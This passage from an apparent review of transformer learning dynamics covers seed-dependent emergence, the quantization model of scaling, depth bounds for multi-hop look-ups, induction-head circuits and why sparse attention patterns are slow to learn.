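This is weaker evidence than the addition experiment. Nearly all the weights came from a single pretrained model, so the result is about whether a model relearns to use what it knows, and much of the split is about answer format. The comparison of sizes is also uneven, because the 1.5B models went through their data five times and the 0.5B models only twice. An appendix also gives 20 restarts per mixture for the 1.5B model instead of 80.

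In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied models trained from scratch, comparing the ten Pythia runs available at each size up to 410 million parameters. On a task that requires repeating an earlier pattern, all ten runs succeeded at 160 and 410 million parameters. At smaller sizes, some runs succeeded and others never did. Larger models also learned the task earlier on average, which Baherwani and colleagues attribute to larger models learning the necessary attention patterns more easily. The pattern matches what Zhao and colleagues found, but ten runs give only a rough estimate of the odds of success at each size, and the main results score each task on a single prompt.

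### Many jumps that add up to a smooth curve

If models gain abilities abruptly, it may seem odd that their average loss falls so smoothly with size. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, explain how both can be true. They suppose that what a model learns comes in separate pieces, called quanta, such as a fact or a small algorithm. A model either has a quantum or lacks it, and it learns the most often used ones first. The share of predictions that need quantum number *k* follows a power law:

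$$p_k \propto k^{-(\alpha+1)}$$

Suppose that a prediction has loss *b* before the model learns the quantum it needs, and a lower loss *a* afterwards. A model that has learned the first *n* quanta then has an average loss of

$$L_n = a + (b-a)\sum_{k>n} p_k \;\approx\; a + c\,n^{-\alpha}$$

where *c* is a constant. The sum covers the quanta that the model still lacks. Each new quantum removes one term, which is a small, sudden gain, but there are so many terms that the total seems to fall smoothly. If every quantum takes up *C* parameters, a model with *N* parameters has room for about *N*/*C* of them, and the loss above the floor *a* falls in proportion to *N* to the power −α.

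Michaud and colleagues tested the idea on an artificial problem with 500 subtasks, some far more frequent than others. In each subtask, a network must determine whether the number of ones among three particular bits, out of 100, is odd or even. They trained networks with a single hidden layer of 10 to 500 neurons. Each subtask had a rough size threshold below which networks failed and above which they succeeded, and this threshold was generally lower for the more common subtasks. The average loss still followed a power law.

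Real text fits the idea of quanta less neatly. In the Pythia models, the loss on some tokens dropped sharply at one size, but on most tokens it improved at several sizes. Michaud and colleagues suggest that predicting these tokens draws on several quanta, though they concede that treating learning as gradual might be simpler. They also had only one run per size and say that some of the sharp drops could be random variation between seeds. However, *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) cites a later study by Kangaslahti and colleagues that split language-model loss by groups of examples and found breakthroughs that the overall average had hidden.

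Michaud and colleagues looked for quanta directly by taking 10,000 tokens that the smallest Pythia model predicted well and grouping those that depended on the weights in a similar way. Many groups made sense, such as one for continuing a numerical sequence. Group sizes followed a power law with an exponent of about −1.24, compared with the theory's prediction of −1.08. The method's uncertainty is at least 0.2, so this is only a loose check of the theory.

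The quantization model treats quanta as independent, and *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) objects that this leaves out how skills build on one another. For example, induction heads need a previous-token head. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that the model predicts the effect of size on loss well but usually underestimates the effect of longer training.

If the model is roughly right, the size at which a language model gains a skill depends on how often the training text requires it. Suppose each quantum takes 1,000 parameters. The 50,000th most used skill would then appear only in a language model with at least 50 million parameters, although the skill itself takes only 1,000. A language model trained on this skill alone could be far smaller. Adding parameters might not help if the training text has too few examples of the skill. *Data-Constrained Language Model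 Pretraining* (2026) uses the same model to argue that size and the amount of unique text jointly limit how many skills a language model can learn.

### How many runs it takes to find a minimum size

If success depends on the seed, finding the smallest size that works means estimating the success rate at each size. If 5% of runs succeed at some size, a study with one run would miss the ability 95% of the time, and a study with ten runs would miss it 60% of the time. It takes 59 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one success. Zhao and colleagues trained 200 runs per size on addition. Even if all 200 runs at one size failed, that would show with 95% confidence only that the success rate is below about 1.5%.

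A single successful training run shows that a model size is sufficient, so the smallest size known to work can fall just because someone trains more models using the same method. Repeated failures make it less likely that a size is sufficient, but only a proof can rule it out, like the one for induction heads in a single layer.

The right figure also depends on its purpose. A researcher who wants to know what a circuit requires needs the smallest size at which any run succeeds, which is size 1 or lower in the imaginary family above. A researcher who can train only one model needs a size at which nearly all runs succeed, which is size 5. For the repetition task in Pythia, a study with one seed per size could have reported a minimum of 160 million parameters or something smaller, depending on which seeds it used.

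## How much depth harder tasks need, and what can replace it

Two layers are enough for an induction head, which does a single look-up, but many questions need several look-ups in a row. To name the capital of the country where a song's composer was born, a model has to find the composer before the country, and the country before the capital. For one kind of chain, a model with 12 layers can follow about two thousand look-ups, compared with 11 if every extra look-up took an extra layer.

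### The k-hop task

Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth*, turned such chains into a test called the k-hop task, in which the model must repeat the induction step k times. In the string baebcabebdea, the chain starts from the final a. The most recent earlier a is at position 6, and b comes right after it, so one hop gives b.

The second hop starts from that b, at position 7, and uses only the text before it. The most recent earlier b is at position 4, and c comes right after it, so two hops give c. The b at position 9, which is followed by d, doesn't count because it comes after position 7. A third hop needs an earlier c, but there is none, so the right output for three hops is a special blank symbol.

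### Why k hops need only about log k layers

The obvious circuit has one layer for the previous-token head and then one layer per hop. But attention runs at every position at once, so each position can compute its own next hop in advance, and later layers can combine these hops into longer ones. The table shows where one, two and four hops lead from each position in the same string.

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
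|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | b | a | e | b | c | a | b | e | b | d | e | a |
| One hop | – | – | – | 2 | – | 3 | 5 | 4 | 8 | – | 9 | 7 |
| Two hops | – | – | – | – | – | – | – | 2 | 4 | – | 8 | 5 |
| Four hops | – | – | – | – | – | – | – | – | – | – | 2 | – |

The chain from the e at position 11 goes to positions 9, 8, 4 and 2. The first two layers form an ordinary induction circuit, which stores the one-hop result at every position. In the third layer, position 11 attends to position 9 and copies the 8 stored there, which is position 11's two-hop result. In the same layer, position 8 attends to position 4 and copies the 2 stored there. In the fourth layer, position 11 attends to position 8 and copies that 2. The circuit has now followed all four hops to the a at position 2, using four layers instead of five.

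The saving grows quickly, because each further layer doubles the length of the look-up already done. Sanford and colleagues proved that a transformer can do k hops with

$$\text{depth} = \lfloor \log_2 k \rfloor + 2$$

The brackets mean rounding down. Each layer needs only one head, and the width doesn't grow with k or with the length of the text. Twelve layers are enough for 2,047 hops, which is more than the number of tokens GPT-2 small can process at once.

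In *Limit Analysis for Symbolic Multi-Step Reasoning Tasks*, Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025) derived nearly the same numbers for a different task. Their input lists the links of a chain as pairs, such as 1–2, 2–3 and 3–4, possibly out of order. They assumed that information can pass from an earlier position to a later one only if the two are neighbours in a pair or already share a value. Under this assumption, a model with L attention layers can follow between 2^(L−1) − 1 and (3^(L−1) − 1)/2 links, depending on the order of the pairs.

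The lower figure equals the number of hops allowed by Sanford and colleagues' formula. It applies when the pairs are in order, so that each layer joins two stretches of the chain into one. If the order is scrambled in the right way, a position in the middle of a chain can pick up the stretches on both sides at once, which triples the length. Four layers can then follow up to 13 links instead of 7. Tian and colleagues also trained a three-layer model that reached its predicted maximum of 4 links. A model that moved information in some other way could exceed these limits.

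### What trained models of different depths can do

Sanford and colleagues trained transformers with 2 to 6 layers and between 500,000 and 5 million parameters. Each text was 100 tokens long, used four symbols, and came with a number of hops between 0 and 16, so each model had to learn every chain length.

The four-layer model did well on up to 4 hops, the five-layer model on up to 8 and the six-layer model on up to 16. Each extra layer roughly doubled the longest chain the model handled well. The test stopped at 16 hops, so the six-layer model may be able to handle more. From a closer analysis, Sanford and colleagues put the threshold at the value given by the formula, which would be 7 hops for four layers and 15 for five.

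The same pattern held in wider models, so a lack of width probably doesn't explain the shallow models' failures. The trained models also seem to use something like the doubling circuit, since their heads attended to the positions a chain reaches after intermediate numbers of hops. When training data were scarce, the deeper models generalised better to new texts.

### A lower bound that rests on a conjecture

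The formula gives a sufficient number of layers, but a cleverer circuit might need fewer. To rule this out, Sanford and colleagues compared a transformer with a cluster of computers. Each machine holds a small part of the input. In every round, it can do any amount of computation on what it holds, then exchange a limited amount of data with the others. Sanford and colleagues proved that such a cluster can imitate each layer of a transformer in a fixed number of rounds, as long as the number of heads and the width are small compared with the length of the text.

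Computer scientists believe these clusters are slow at distinguishing one ring of *n* nodes from two separate rings of *n*/2 nodes, given a list of the links. Every node has two neighbours in both cases, so a small part of the list isn't enough to tell them apart. The doubling method takes about log *n* rounds, and according to the 1-versus-2-cycle conjecture, no method can improve on this by more than a constant factor.

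Following a ring is a chain of look-ups, so a transformer that did k hops with too few layers would give the cluster a method faster than the conjecture allows. If the conjecture is true, the number of layers must grow at least in proportion to log k. This bound holds when k grows as a power of the text's length, up to its square root, and the number of heads times the width grows more slowly than k. The constant of proportionality is unknown, so the bound doesn't rule out a circuit with, say, half as many layers as the known one.

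The conjecture had not been refuted as of October 2026. Two papers from that month, *Improved Massively Parallel Shortest Path Computation* (2026) and *Parallel Edge Ranking of Trees* (2026), treat it as a current barrier. *OpenAI Math* (2026) lists 40 groups of results in theoretical computer science that an unreleased OpenAI model had produced by 7 October. They include a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, another well-known hardness assumption, but nothing on the cycle problem.

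A proof of the cycle conjecture would be a major result in its own right. *Simulations between Strongly Sublinear MPC and Node-Capacitated Clique* (2025) explains that it would separate two standard classes of problems, P and NC¹, by showing that ordinary computers can efficiently solve some problems that circuits of logarithmic depth can't solve.

### A lower bound without a conjecture

Chen, Peng and Wu (2024), in *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer*, proved a limit on depth that doesn't depend on any conjecture. Their task, sequential function composition, is a different kind of chain. Suppose a prompt lists the timetables for a journey of several legs, starting with the last leg, and ends with the starting city and the days of travel. Each leg's destination depends on the city where it starts and, after the first leg, also on the day. The model has to name the final city.

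Doubling doesn't work here, because a position among the timetables would need the day of travel to join two legs into one. The days come after the timetables, and in nearly all language models a position can attend only to itself and to earlier tokens. Only the positions at the end can use both the timetables and the days, and they have to work through the legs one at a time.

A small model with L + 1 layers can do a journey of L legs. Chen and colleagues proved that a model with L layers can't, if it has *H* heads that each carry *d* numbers of *p* bits, the prompt has *n* tokens, and

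$$H \times d \times p \le n^{\,2^{-4L}}$$

The depth needed depends on the direction of attention. In an encoder, a number of layers proportional to log L is enough, because tokens can also attend to later ones.

The proof extends the game between Alice and Bob to a line of players, each holding one part of the prompt, who exchange messages once per layer. After each exchange, Chen and colleagues pick out a large set of timetables that have produced identical messages so far. If the set is still large enough after the last exchange, it includes timetables that lead to different cities, and the final player can't tell them apart. The argument works when each part of the prompt is far longer than the part after it, which may be why the exponent in the theorem is so small.

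That exponent is 1/16 for one layer, 1/256 for two and 1/4,096 for three. The theorem rules out even a tiny two-layer model with *H* × *d* × *p* = 2, such as one with a single head that carries one two-bit number, only if *n* to the power 1/256 is at least 2. That means a prompt of 2²⁵⁶ tokens, or about 10⁷⁷. For a two-layer model with the 12 heads of GPT-2 small, each carrying 64 numbers of 16 bits, the prompt would need about 10¹⁰⁴⁷ tokens. So the theorem doesn't rule out any multi-layer model at a prompt length that could occur in practice. It does establish that a model with L layers has to grow like some power of the prompt's length, while a model with one more layer hardly has to grow at all.

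With 12 layers, the known constructions can handle 2,047 hops in the k-hop task but only 11 legs of the journey. The depth a chain needs therefore depends on its length and on whether the model can do part of the computation in advance at earlier positions.

### Replacing layers with heads, MLPs and precision

Some tasks don't need the extra depth they seem to require. The Markov chains that Edelman and colleagues used are of order 1, meaning that only the current symbol affects the next one. In a chain of order k, the next symbol depends on the last k symbols, so a model has to find earlier occurrences of those k symbols in the same order and count what followed them.

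An attention-only transformer can do this in two layers if the first layer has k heads. One head attends one place back, the next attends two places back, and so on, which gives each position a record of the k symbols before it. An induction head in the second layer then matches the whole record.

Rajaraman, Bondaschi and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers on Markov Data*, showed that extra layers can replace the extra heads. With one head per layer, each position first fetches the symbol one place back, which gives it a record of two symbols. It then fetches the two-symbol record from two places back, which gives it four. The number of layers grows only like log k. (Their formula, log₂(k + 1) rounded up, gives a single layer when k is 1, so it probably leaves out the layer that does the matching.)

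With MLPs and layer normalisation, which rescales each vector to a standard length, the number of layers doesn't have to grow with k. Rajaraman, Bondaschi and colleagues constructed a circuit with three layers and one head per layer that works for every k. The first head attends to the last k positions, with weights proportional to 1, 3, 9 and so on from the newest symbol to the oldest. When k is 3, the symbols A, B, A (oldest first) give a mixture of 10/13 A and 3/13 B, and A, A, B give 12/13 A and 1/13 B. Each sequence of k symbols gives a different mixture.

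The second layer makes the same kind of mixture from the k symbols before each position. The third layer compares the current mixture with the stored ones, and the match is perfect only where all k symbols agree. Normalisation puts the mixtures on the same scale so that differences in their size don't affect the comparison.

Using fewer layers and heads requires more precision. Packing Alice's bits into one average took weights of 8, 4, 2 and 1, and the same packing here needs roughly one more bit of precision for each extra symbol.

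*What One Cannot, Two Can* (2025) then showed that the third layer is unnecessary. The two mixtures don't depend on each other, so two heads in the first layer can make both at once. Another construction uses only one head in each layer. For three symbols and texts of 100 tokens, the study's formulas give 8,778 parameters for the three-layer circuit and 6,132 for the two-layer one, for any k. A single layer of reasonable size can't handle even k = 1 on long texts, so two layers is the minimum depth for chains of any order.

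Trained models have not yet got that far. Edelman and colleagues reported that models with a single head could not learn Markov chains beyond order 1. Rajaraman, Bondaschi and colleagues trained single-head models for longer, and those with two layers learned chains of order 4, while those with three layers learned order 8, the highest they tried. The apparent need for more heads was therefore at least partly due to too little training.

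The k comparisons don't depend on one another, so the model can make them in parallel, and a longer pattern needs no more layers. In the k-hop task, by contrast, each hop starts from the result of the previous one.

### How far heads alone can go

Rajaraman, Sundaram and Tesfaye (2026) proved in *The Head Complexity of Boolean Functions in Single-Layer Attention* that a single attention layer with k heads and no MLP can't do k + 1 hops, however wide the layer is and however precise its numbers are.

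The argument is easiest to follow for parity, the question of whether a list of bits contains an odd number of ones. Take one head and two bits. The head's effect on the answer is a fraction with a positive denominator, so only the sign of the numerator *s* matters. Attention adds up contributions from separate positions, so *s* is a constant, plus a term that depends only on the first bit, plus a term that depends only on the second. Therefore

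$$s(0,0)-s(0,1)-s(1,0)+s(1,1)=0$$

because everything cancels. To get parity right, *s* would have to be negative for (0,1) and (1,0), and zero or positive for (0,0) and (1,1). The left side would then be greater than zero, which is impossible.

With k heads, putting the k fractions over a common denominator gives products of k factors, each depending on at most one bit. With k + 1 bits, every product leaves out at least one bit, so the same cancellation happens. Rajaraman, Sundaram and Tesfaye extended this argument to hops by encoding the bits in a k-hop text.

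For parity, the limit is exact, since k heads can handle k bits. For hops, the proof shows only that k heads are too few for k + 1 hops. An attention-only layer with 12 heads therefore can't do 13 hops at any width, but it may not be able to do 12 either.

Extra heads can in principle make up for missing layers, but the number needed quickly becomes impractical. Rajaraman, Sundaram and Tesfaye showed that 2ⁿ heads are enough for any yes-or-no function of *n* bits, and that almost all such functions need a number of heads that grows at least as fast as 2ⁿ/*n*². For 20 bits, 2ⁿ is about a million.

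Width can also replace depth if the layer has an MLP, because a wide enough layer can hold the whole text at one position. This is why Sanford and colleagues' depth bounds require the width to grow more slowly than the length of the text.

### Replacing layers with written steps

A language model can also write down intermediate results before it answers, which researchers call chain of thought. Each token it writes becomes part of the input, so the next pass through the layers can start from an earlier result.

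Chen and colleagues showed that a one-layer model can do a journey task with L legs in L written steps. It writes down the city after each leg and looks up the next one from there. The model's size barely has to grow as the prompt gets longer.

Written steps are less efficient than layers for the k-hop task. Sanford and colleagues proved that a one-layer model needs at least k written tokens, unless the product of its number of heads, width and precision grows at least in proportion to *N*/k⁶, where *N* is the length of the text. Six layers can do 16 hops in a single pass, while a small one-layer model must write at least 16 tokens. A layer updates every position at once, so each layer can double the length of the hops, but a written step adds only one token. For a similar reason, recurrent networks, which process a text one token at a time, need k layers or a width that grows in proportion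 to *N*/k⁶.

The factor k⁶ makes these bounds weak for texts of normal length. For 16 hops, k⁶ is nearly 17 million, so the bound on written steps is weak unless a text is much longer than 17 million tokens. That bound also covers only one-layer models. Sanford and colleagues leave open how written steps and depth combine in deeper models, which include all practical language models.

### How language models use their layers on family stories

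The proofs are about what some setting of the weights could do, but ordinary training may not produce models that use their layers this way. Curth, Lawrence and colleagues tested this in *Do Transformers Use Their Depth Adaptively?* (2026), using short stories about family relations. In a two-hop story, Ana might have a son called Ben, and Ben might have a sister called Clara. The story ends with "Therefore, Clara is Ana's", and the model should continue with "daughter". The stories had 2 to 10 hops. The models came from the GPT-2, Pythia, Phi, Qwen and Llama families and had 120 million to 14 billion parameters.

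Curth and colleagues followed predictions through the layers with the logit lens, which applies the model's final scoring step to the residual stream after an earlier layer. In every model, words for family relations became very probable about two thirds of the way through. In most of the smaller models, this happened at the same layer for short and long stories, and accuracy was poor for both. In the largest models, including Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy began to rise several layers earlier on the short stories than on the long ones.

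They also changed one relation in a story and patched one word at one layer at a time to track how the information moved between words. In longer stories, information generally began to leave the changed word at an earlier layer, so the models spread the work over more layers.

This is some evidence that models use more depth for longer chains, though two earlier studies that Curth and colleagues discuss found no such effect. It doesn't show that the models double the length of their look-ups. The experiments didn't test whether the number of layers grows like log k or in some other way. The patching tests used at most about 30 stories per setting, and only stories in which the changed relation altered the model's answer, whether or not that answer was right.

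The task may also allow shortcuts. There are only 14 possible answers, and each family has three generations. A model could narrow down the answer using the gender of the last person and the total number of generations moved up or down, and it can add up those moves in any order.

Curth and colleagues then trained GPT-2 and Pythia models further on the stories. When they constrained this training to preserve general language ability, the models began to combine information earlier but did not reach plausible answers sooner on the easier stories. With fewer constraints, the models did both and used more layers overall to combine information.

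## What holds small models back: capacity or the search for attention patterns

A small model can fail at a task because it lacks the capacity for the necessary circuit, or because training doesn't find a circuit that would fit. Every training run at that size should fail if capacity is the problem, but if the search is the problem, some runs should succeed, and a hint about where to attend should help the others.

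Baherwani and colleagues gave Pythia models a repetition task, and some small models succeeded while others of the same size never did. This suggests that small models are held back by the search for attention patterns rather than by capacity. A failed run could still have lacked capacity, though, because everything else the model learned has to fit into the same weights. The failed models are probably not just worse in general, since van der Wal and colleagues found that training is largely stable across seeds, with some exceptions.

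### Copying attention patterns into an earlier checkpoint

The prompt in the repetition task is a string that starts with 1 and ends with 9, followed by the same string without the 9. A run succeeds if, at the end of training, the model gives 9 the highest probability as the next token. In the successful runs, the probability of 9 stayed very low and then jumped between two consecutive checkpoints. All-or-nothing scoring can't explain this jump, because it occurred in the probability itself.

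To find the cause, Baherwani and colleagues compared the last checkpoint before the jump with the first one after it. They ran both checkpoints on the prompt, then replaced one head's attention pattern (how it weights the tokens) in the earlier checkpoint with the same head's pattern from the later one. They left the head's value vectors and all the model's parameters unchanged. After testing every head separately, they patched the 16 that most raised the probability of 9 at the same time.

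Patching these heads recovered most of the jump, and patching fewer recovered less. One of the heads had learned to attend to the previous token and another to the token it should copy. Before the jump, both had spread their attention almost evenly. The test also worked on continuing a numbered list and on the name task, where a head that had attended largely to "John" switched to "Mary".

The earlier checkpoint could therefore already do nearly everything except direct its attention. This is good evidence that attention was the last part to develop, but weaker evidence that it is the hard part to learn, because the copying head's pattern already points at the 9, which is the result of the look-up. In the later checkpoint, that result may also depend on earlier heads and MLPs, and the patch supplies all their contributions at once.

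The choice of heads raises further doubts. Baherwani and colleagues chose the 16 heads for their effect on the same prompt they then tested. Sixteen heads make up 4% of the heads in Pythia-410M but two thirds of those in Pythia-14M. The researchers also left out attention sinks, which are heads that attend mostly to the first token regardless of the text. Many of the heads with the largest effects were sinks or were becoming sinks, so part of the improvement may come from heads that stop adding irrelevant information.

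The test also needs a later, successful checkpoint to take the patterns from. It can't show what held back the runs that never succeeded.

These results come from a single prompt, which is narrow evidence, and the jump comes at different steps for different prompts. In Pythia-410M, the sets of 16 heads for different prompts shared about 6 heads on average, far more than chance, but most of each set was specific to its prompt. That comparison includes only runs that could copy on every prompt, and it lists seven of the ten. The other three must have failed on at least one prompt, so the ten successes out of ten at 410 million parameters would fall to seven if the test required copying on every prompt.

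### Why a sparse pattern is slow to learn

In *The emergence of sparse attention*, Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues (2025) use a small mathematical model to explain why attention patterns often form suddenly after a long plateau. The input is a sequence of *T* random vectors of *d* numbers each, and the correct output is a fixed transformation of one of them. The model has to learn both which vector matters and how to transform it.

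At first, attention is uniform, so the relevant vector gets only 1/*T* of it and the signal for learning the transformation is faint. But until the model has learned some of the transformation, attending to the right vector doesn't improve its answers. Let *w* be the progress on the transformation and *a* the relevant vector's lead in attention score. Near the start of training,

$$\frac{dw}{dt}=\frac{1+a}{\sqrt{d}\,T}\qquad\qquad \frac{da}{dt}=\frac{w}{\sqrt{d}\,T}$$

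Both start at zero, so at first only *w* grows. Then each speeds up the other, and the plateau ends abruptly. Doubling *T* halves both rates and makes the plateau slightly more than twice as long.

The effect can be much stronger in a real transformer. Zucchet and colleagues also trained four-layer models on prompts made of pairs of tokens. When one token appears again, the model must recall its partner, which requires an induction head. Doubling the number of pairs made learning take almost five times as long, perhaps because the model has to learn two attention patterns together.

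Repetition in the data shortened the plateau. Showing the relevant pair several times in a prompt made learning up to four times as fast, and using some tokens more often across prompts made it up to twice as fast. With too much repetition, however, the models learned shortcuts, such as choosing the most frequent partner, that failed on prompts without repetition.

### Patterns that training can't find

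Ordinary text has no single correct attention pattern to compare a model with, so Baherwani and colleagues also trained models on two artificial tasks.

In the first task, the model sees 16 random bits and must produce 16 more. Each output bit is the parity of the input bits at three positions, which stay fixed throughout a training run. A one-layer model with eight heads learned the task in sudden steps. In the most closely examined step, the loss on one output bit fell to zero just as two heads focused on the right inputs.

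The difficulty depended on the number of inputs and on how many of them each output used. With 8 inputs, the model learned every version. With 16, it struggled when each output used about half of them. With 32, it learned almost nothing in 10,000 steps, except when each output used a single input or all of them.

The number of possible attention patterns varies in a similar way. There are 70 ways to choose half of 8 inputs, 12,870 ways to choose half of 16 and about 601 million ways to choose half of 32, but only one way to choose all the inputs. Finding only some of the relevant bits also doesn't help a model predict parity, because the parity of three random bits can't be predicted better than chance from two of them. Most patterns in language are probably easier to find, because attending to part of the relevant context usually improves predictions a little.

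The second task uses cellular automata, which are rows of coloured cells. Each cell's colour depends on three neighbouring cells in the row before, according to one of 256 rules, and the model has to infer the rule from earlier rows. The right attention pattern is simple and always the same, but plateaus lasted longer when the rows were longer. Four-layer models made no progress in 10,000 steps when each row had 512 cells.

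Baherwani and colleagues then added a fixed bonus to the attention scores of the correct positions in every head. On the second task, the plateau shrank to about 100 steps, regardless of row length. On a hard version of the parity task, with eight of the 16 inputs per output, the model made almost no progress in 10,000 steps without the bonus, but learned the task in under 1,000 with it.

Once the bonus supplied the attention patterns, the models easily learned the rest of the computation. This doesn't quite prove that they could have stored the patterns without the bonus. There is little doubt for the cellular automata, though, because the same kind of model learned the same pattern on shorter rows.

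But in both tasks the positions to find are fixed, whereas an induction head has to find a position from the content of the text. Baherwani and colleagues warn that attention patterns that depend on content may behave differently.

They also tried a hint that can be applied to language. Before training 160-million-parameter models on ordinary text, they trained them briefly on artificial data, either nested brackets or cellular automata. Over four seeds, these models tended to learn to repeat a word from the prompt earlier than models without this preparation, but they showed no consistent gain in continuing numbered lists. The timing of at least the word-repeating skill can therefore change while model size stays the same.

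### The parts of an induction head

An induction head is a better test of content-based attention. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, trained a two-layer attention-only model on sequences of images. Each sequence has two handwritten characters, each followed by a label, and then a third character of the same kind as one of the first two. The labels are assigned at random in each sequence, so the model has to find the matching character and copy its label. For a long time it only chose at random between the two labels in the sequence, with 50% accuracy. Then accuracy rose suddenly to nearly 100%.

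The induction circuit for this task has three parts. The first layer records what came before each label, the second layer matches that record with the final character, and the circuit copies the label to the output. Singh and colleagues studied these parts by clamping, or holding some internal values at their correct settings throughout training. Matching and copying each improved almost smoothly when they clamped the other two parts. When the model had to learn two or three parts together, the sudden drop in loss came back.

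A simplified version of their toy model shows why. Let *a*, *b* and *c* measure how well the three parts work, with 1 as perfect:

$$L=\tfrac{1}{2}(1-abc)^2\qquad\qquad \frac{da}{dt}=(1-abc)\,bc$$

If all three are at 0.1, *a* grows at a rate of about 0.01. If *b* and *c* are already 1, it grows at 0.9, about 90 times as fast. So improving one part helps little while the others barely work.

How hard each part is to learn depends on the data. More kinds of character slowed the matching but not the copying, and more labels slowed the copying but not the matching. Singh and colleagues suggest that a larger vocabulary could delay induction heads in language models by slowing the copying.

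### Competing circuits

The same circuit can also form in several places in a model. In *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks*, Musat, Pimentel and colleagues (2026) trained a model with three layers and one head per layer. The previous-token head and the induction head can be in layers 1 and 2, 1 and 3, or 2 and 3. They varied two of the starting weights and recorded which circuit formed.

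The circuits in layers 1 and 2 and in layers 1 and 3 use the same previous-token head, so they can develop together. The circuit in layers 2 and 3 needs layer 2 for a different function, so it competes with both. Small changes in the starting weights could change whether it or the others form.

The circuit in layers 1 and 2 seemed to need a large starting weight from the circuit in layers 2 and 3 as well as one of its own, perhaps because this suppressed the third circuit. All three circuits do the same job, so the starting weights in this experiment determined only which layers the circuit formed in. But the experiment shows how an arbitrary difference between seeds can determine which of several circuits forms.

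Memorised facts can also delay an induction head. If "Turing" usually follows "Alan", a model can learn that pair and get most cases right without looking back at the text. Only the remaining cases then train the induction head. Musat and colleagues proved, for a simplified two-layer model, that the training signal for the induction head shrinks to a fraction

$$r+(1-r)\,v$$

Here *r* is the share of tokens too rare to memorise, and *v* is the share of common tokens with an unusual successor. With *r* at 10% and *v* at 20%, the induction head gets 28% of the signal it would otherwise get.

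They also proved that the signal grows in proportion to how often the relevant pair occurs in the text, but Aoyama and colleagues found no significant speed-up from repeated pairs in real text.

### More heads, larger heads or more layers

If the search is the bottleneck, extra heads should help even when the finished circuit doesn't need them. Singh and colleagues tested this by disabling all but one of the eight heads in the second layer throughout training. Whichever head they kept, the model still learned the task almost perfectly, but later than with all eight.

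Baherwani and colleagues found the same on their artificial tasks, where more heads always reduced the final loss. They suggest that each head is a separate chance to find the right pattern. If each head independently had a 5% chance of finding it by some point in training, at least one would succeed 34% of the time with 8 heads and 81% of the time with 32.

They then kept the total width at 128 and divided it among different numbers of heads. With 128 heads of width 1, the model still learned the parity task quickly, but it learned the cellular automata much more slowly, probably because a head must be wide enough to carry information about the rule. The minimum useful head size therefore depends on the task. Once heads reach that size, using the remaining width for more heads helps more than making each head larger.

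Zucchet and colleagues found a small effect in the opposite direction. On their single-vector task, doubling the number of heads lengthened the plateau by about 12%. They did not tune the learning rate for each size, which could explain the effect. The task also marks the relevant vector with an extra number, so additional heads may have little to search for.

The parity task is the clearest case of models that have enough capacity but fail to find the solution. One-layer models learned it reliably, while models with 8 or 12 layers failed within 10,000 steps. A 12-layer model could use the one-layer solution if its other layers added nothing, so a lack of capacity can't be the reason. More layers helped on the cellular automata, where the model first has to infer the rule.

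The bottleneck also depends on the architecture. MLP-Mixer, a network that replaces attention with learned connections between fixed positions, learned the parity task about ten times as fast as a transformer but did worse on the cellular automata.

In Pythia, the number of heads rises from 24 in the 14M model to 384 in the 410M model, which is consistent with the larger models' better success rate. But width and depth also increase. Pythia-1B would be a useful test because it has fewer but larger heads than Pythia-410M. If the number of heads matters most, Pythia-1B should learn the repetition task later than Pythia-410M. But the ten-seed comparison stops at 410 million parameters.

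### Whether larger models form circuits earlier

Baherwani and colleagues found that larger models learned their tasks earlier on average, while Tigges and colleagues found that circuits form after similar amounts of training at every size. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) seems to support the first result. It compared previous-token heads across several seeds at four Pythia sizes and found that in larger models, attention to the previous token starts to rise earlier, rises more steeply and reaches a higher peak.

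| Study | Sizes | What it measured | Do larger models get there earlier? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tigges and colleagues | 70M to 12B | Preference for right over wrong answers, and strength of the heads in the circuit | Only up to a certain size |
| Aoyama and colleagues | 50M to 7B | Attention of the strongest induction head | No clear effect |
| *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* | 14M to 410M | Attention to the previous token | Yes |
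| Baherwani and colleagues | 14M to 410M | Whether the right token ranks first on one prompt | Yes, on average |

Much of the conflict disappears when we compare the model sizes each study covers. On the name task, Tigges and colleagues also saw Pythia-70M fail and Pythia-160M learn more slowly than the models from 410M to 2.8B. Their claim of similar timing is strongest for sizes that the ten-seed study doesn't include. Size seems to help up to a few hundred million parameters and much less after that.

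The tasks differ too. In Baherwani and colleagues' simplest test, the model had to complete "atten-" with "tion" when the word had already appeared. Even small models learned this early, as we would expect if induction heads form at similar times in models of different sizes. The longer repetition task probably needs more than induction heads.

Variation across random seeds suggests the same thing. In six training set-ups, Aoyama and colleagues found that induction heads formed at nearly the same point with each of three seeds, while the time of success on the repetition task varied widely. Chance may therefore affect the formation of induction heads less than the formation of whatever else this longer task requires.

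The choice of measure can also create a difference between small and large models. If accuracy counts only the top-ranked token, it doesn't improve when the correct token rises from last place among 50,257 to second. Aoyama and colleagues found that this accuracy rises slightly later than the attention of the induction heads. If a small model forms its induction heads on time but they end up weaker, the correct token may reach first place much later or never.

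Baherwani and colleagues report that most seeds fail the name task even at about the size of GPT-2 small, but Tigges and colleagues count Pythia-160M as having learned it. The disagreement probably arises because Tigges and colleagues measured the gap between the model's scores for the two names, and a model can score "Mary" above "John" while ranking some other word above both.

Scoring can't explain why previous-token heads start forming earlier in larger models, because that result comes directly from the attention patterns. Larger models might form these heads sooner without completing the rest of the induction circuit any sooner. Alternatively, induction heads might also form somewhat earlier in larger models, but between Pythia's checkpoints at steps 512 and 1,000, so the difference wouldn't be visible.

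The largest Pythia models are harder to explain. Pythia-12B has 1,440 heads, nearly four times as many as Pythia-410M, yet it learned the name task more slowly. If more heads always made the right pattern easier to find, Pythia-12B should have been among the fastest. The causal tests and the artificial tasks all used models well below 1 billion parameters, so they give no direct evidence about what slows learning in models as large as Pythia-12B.

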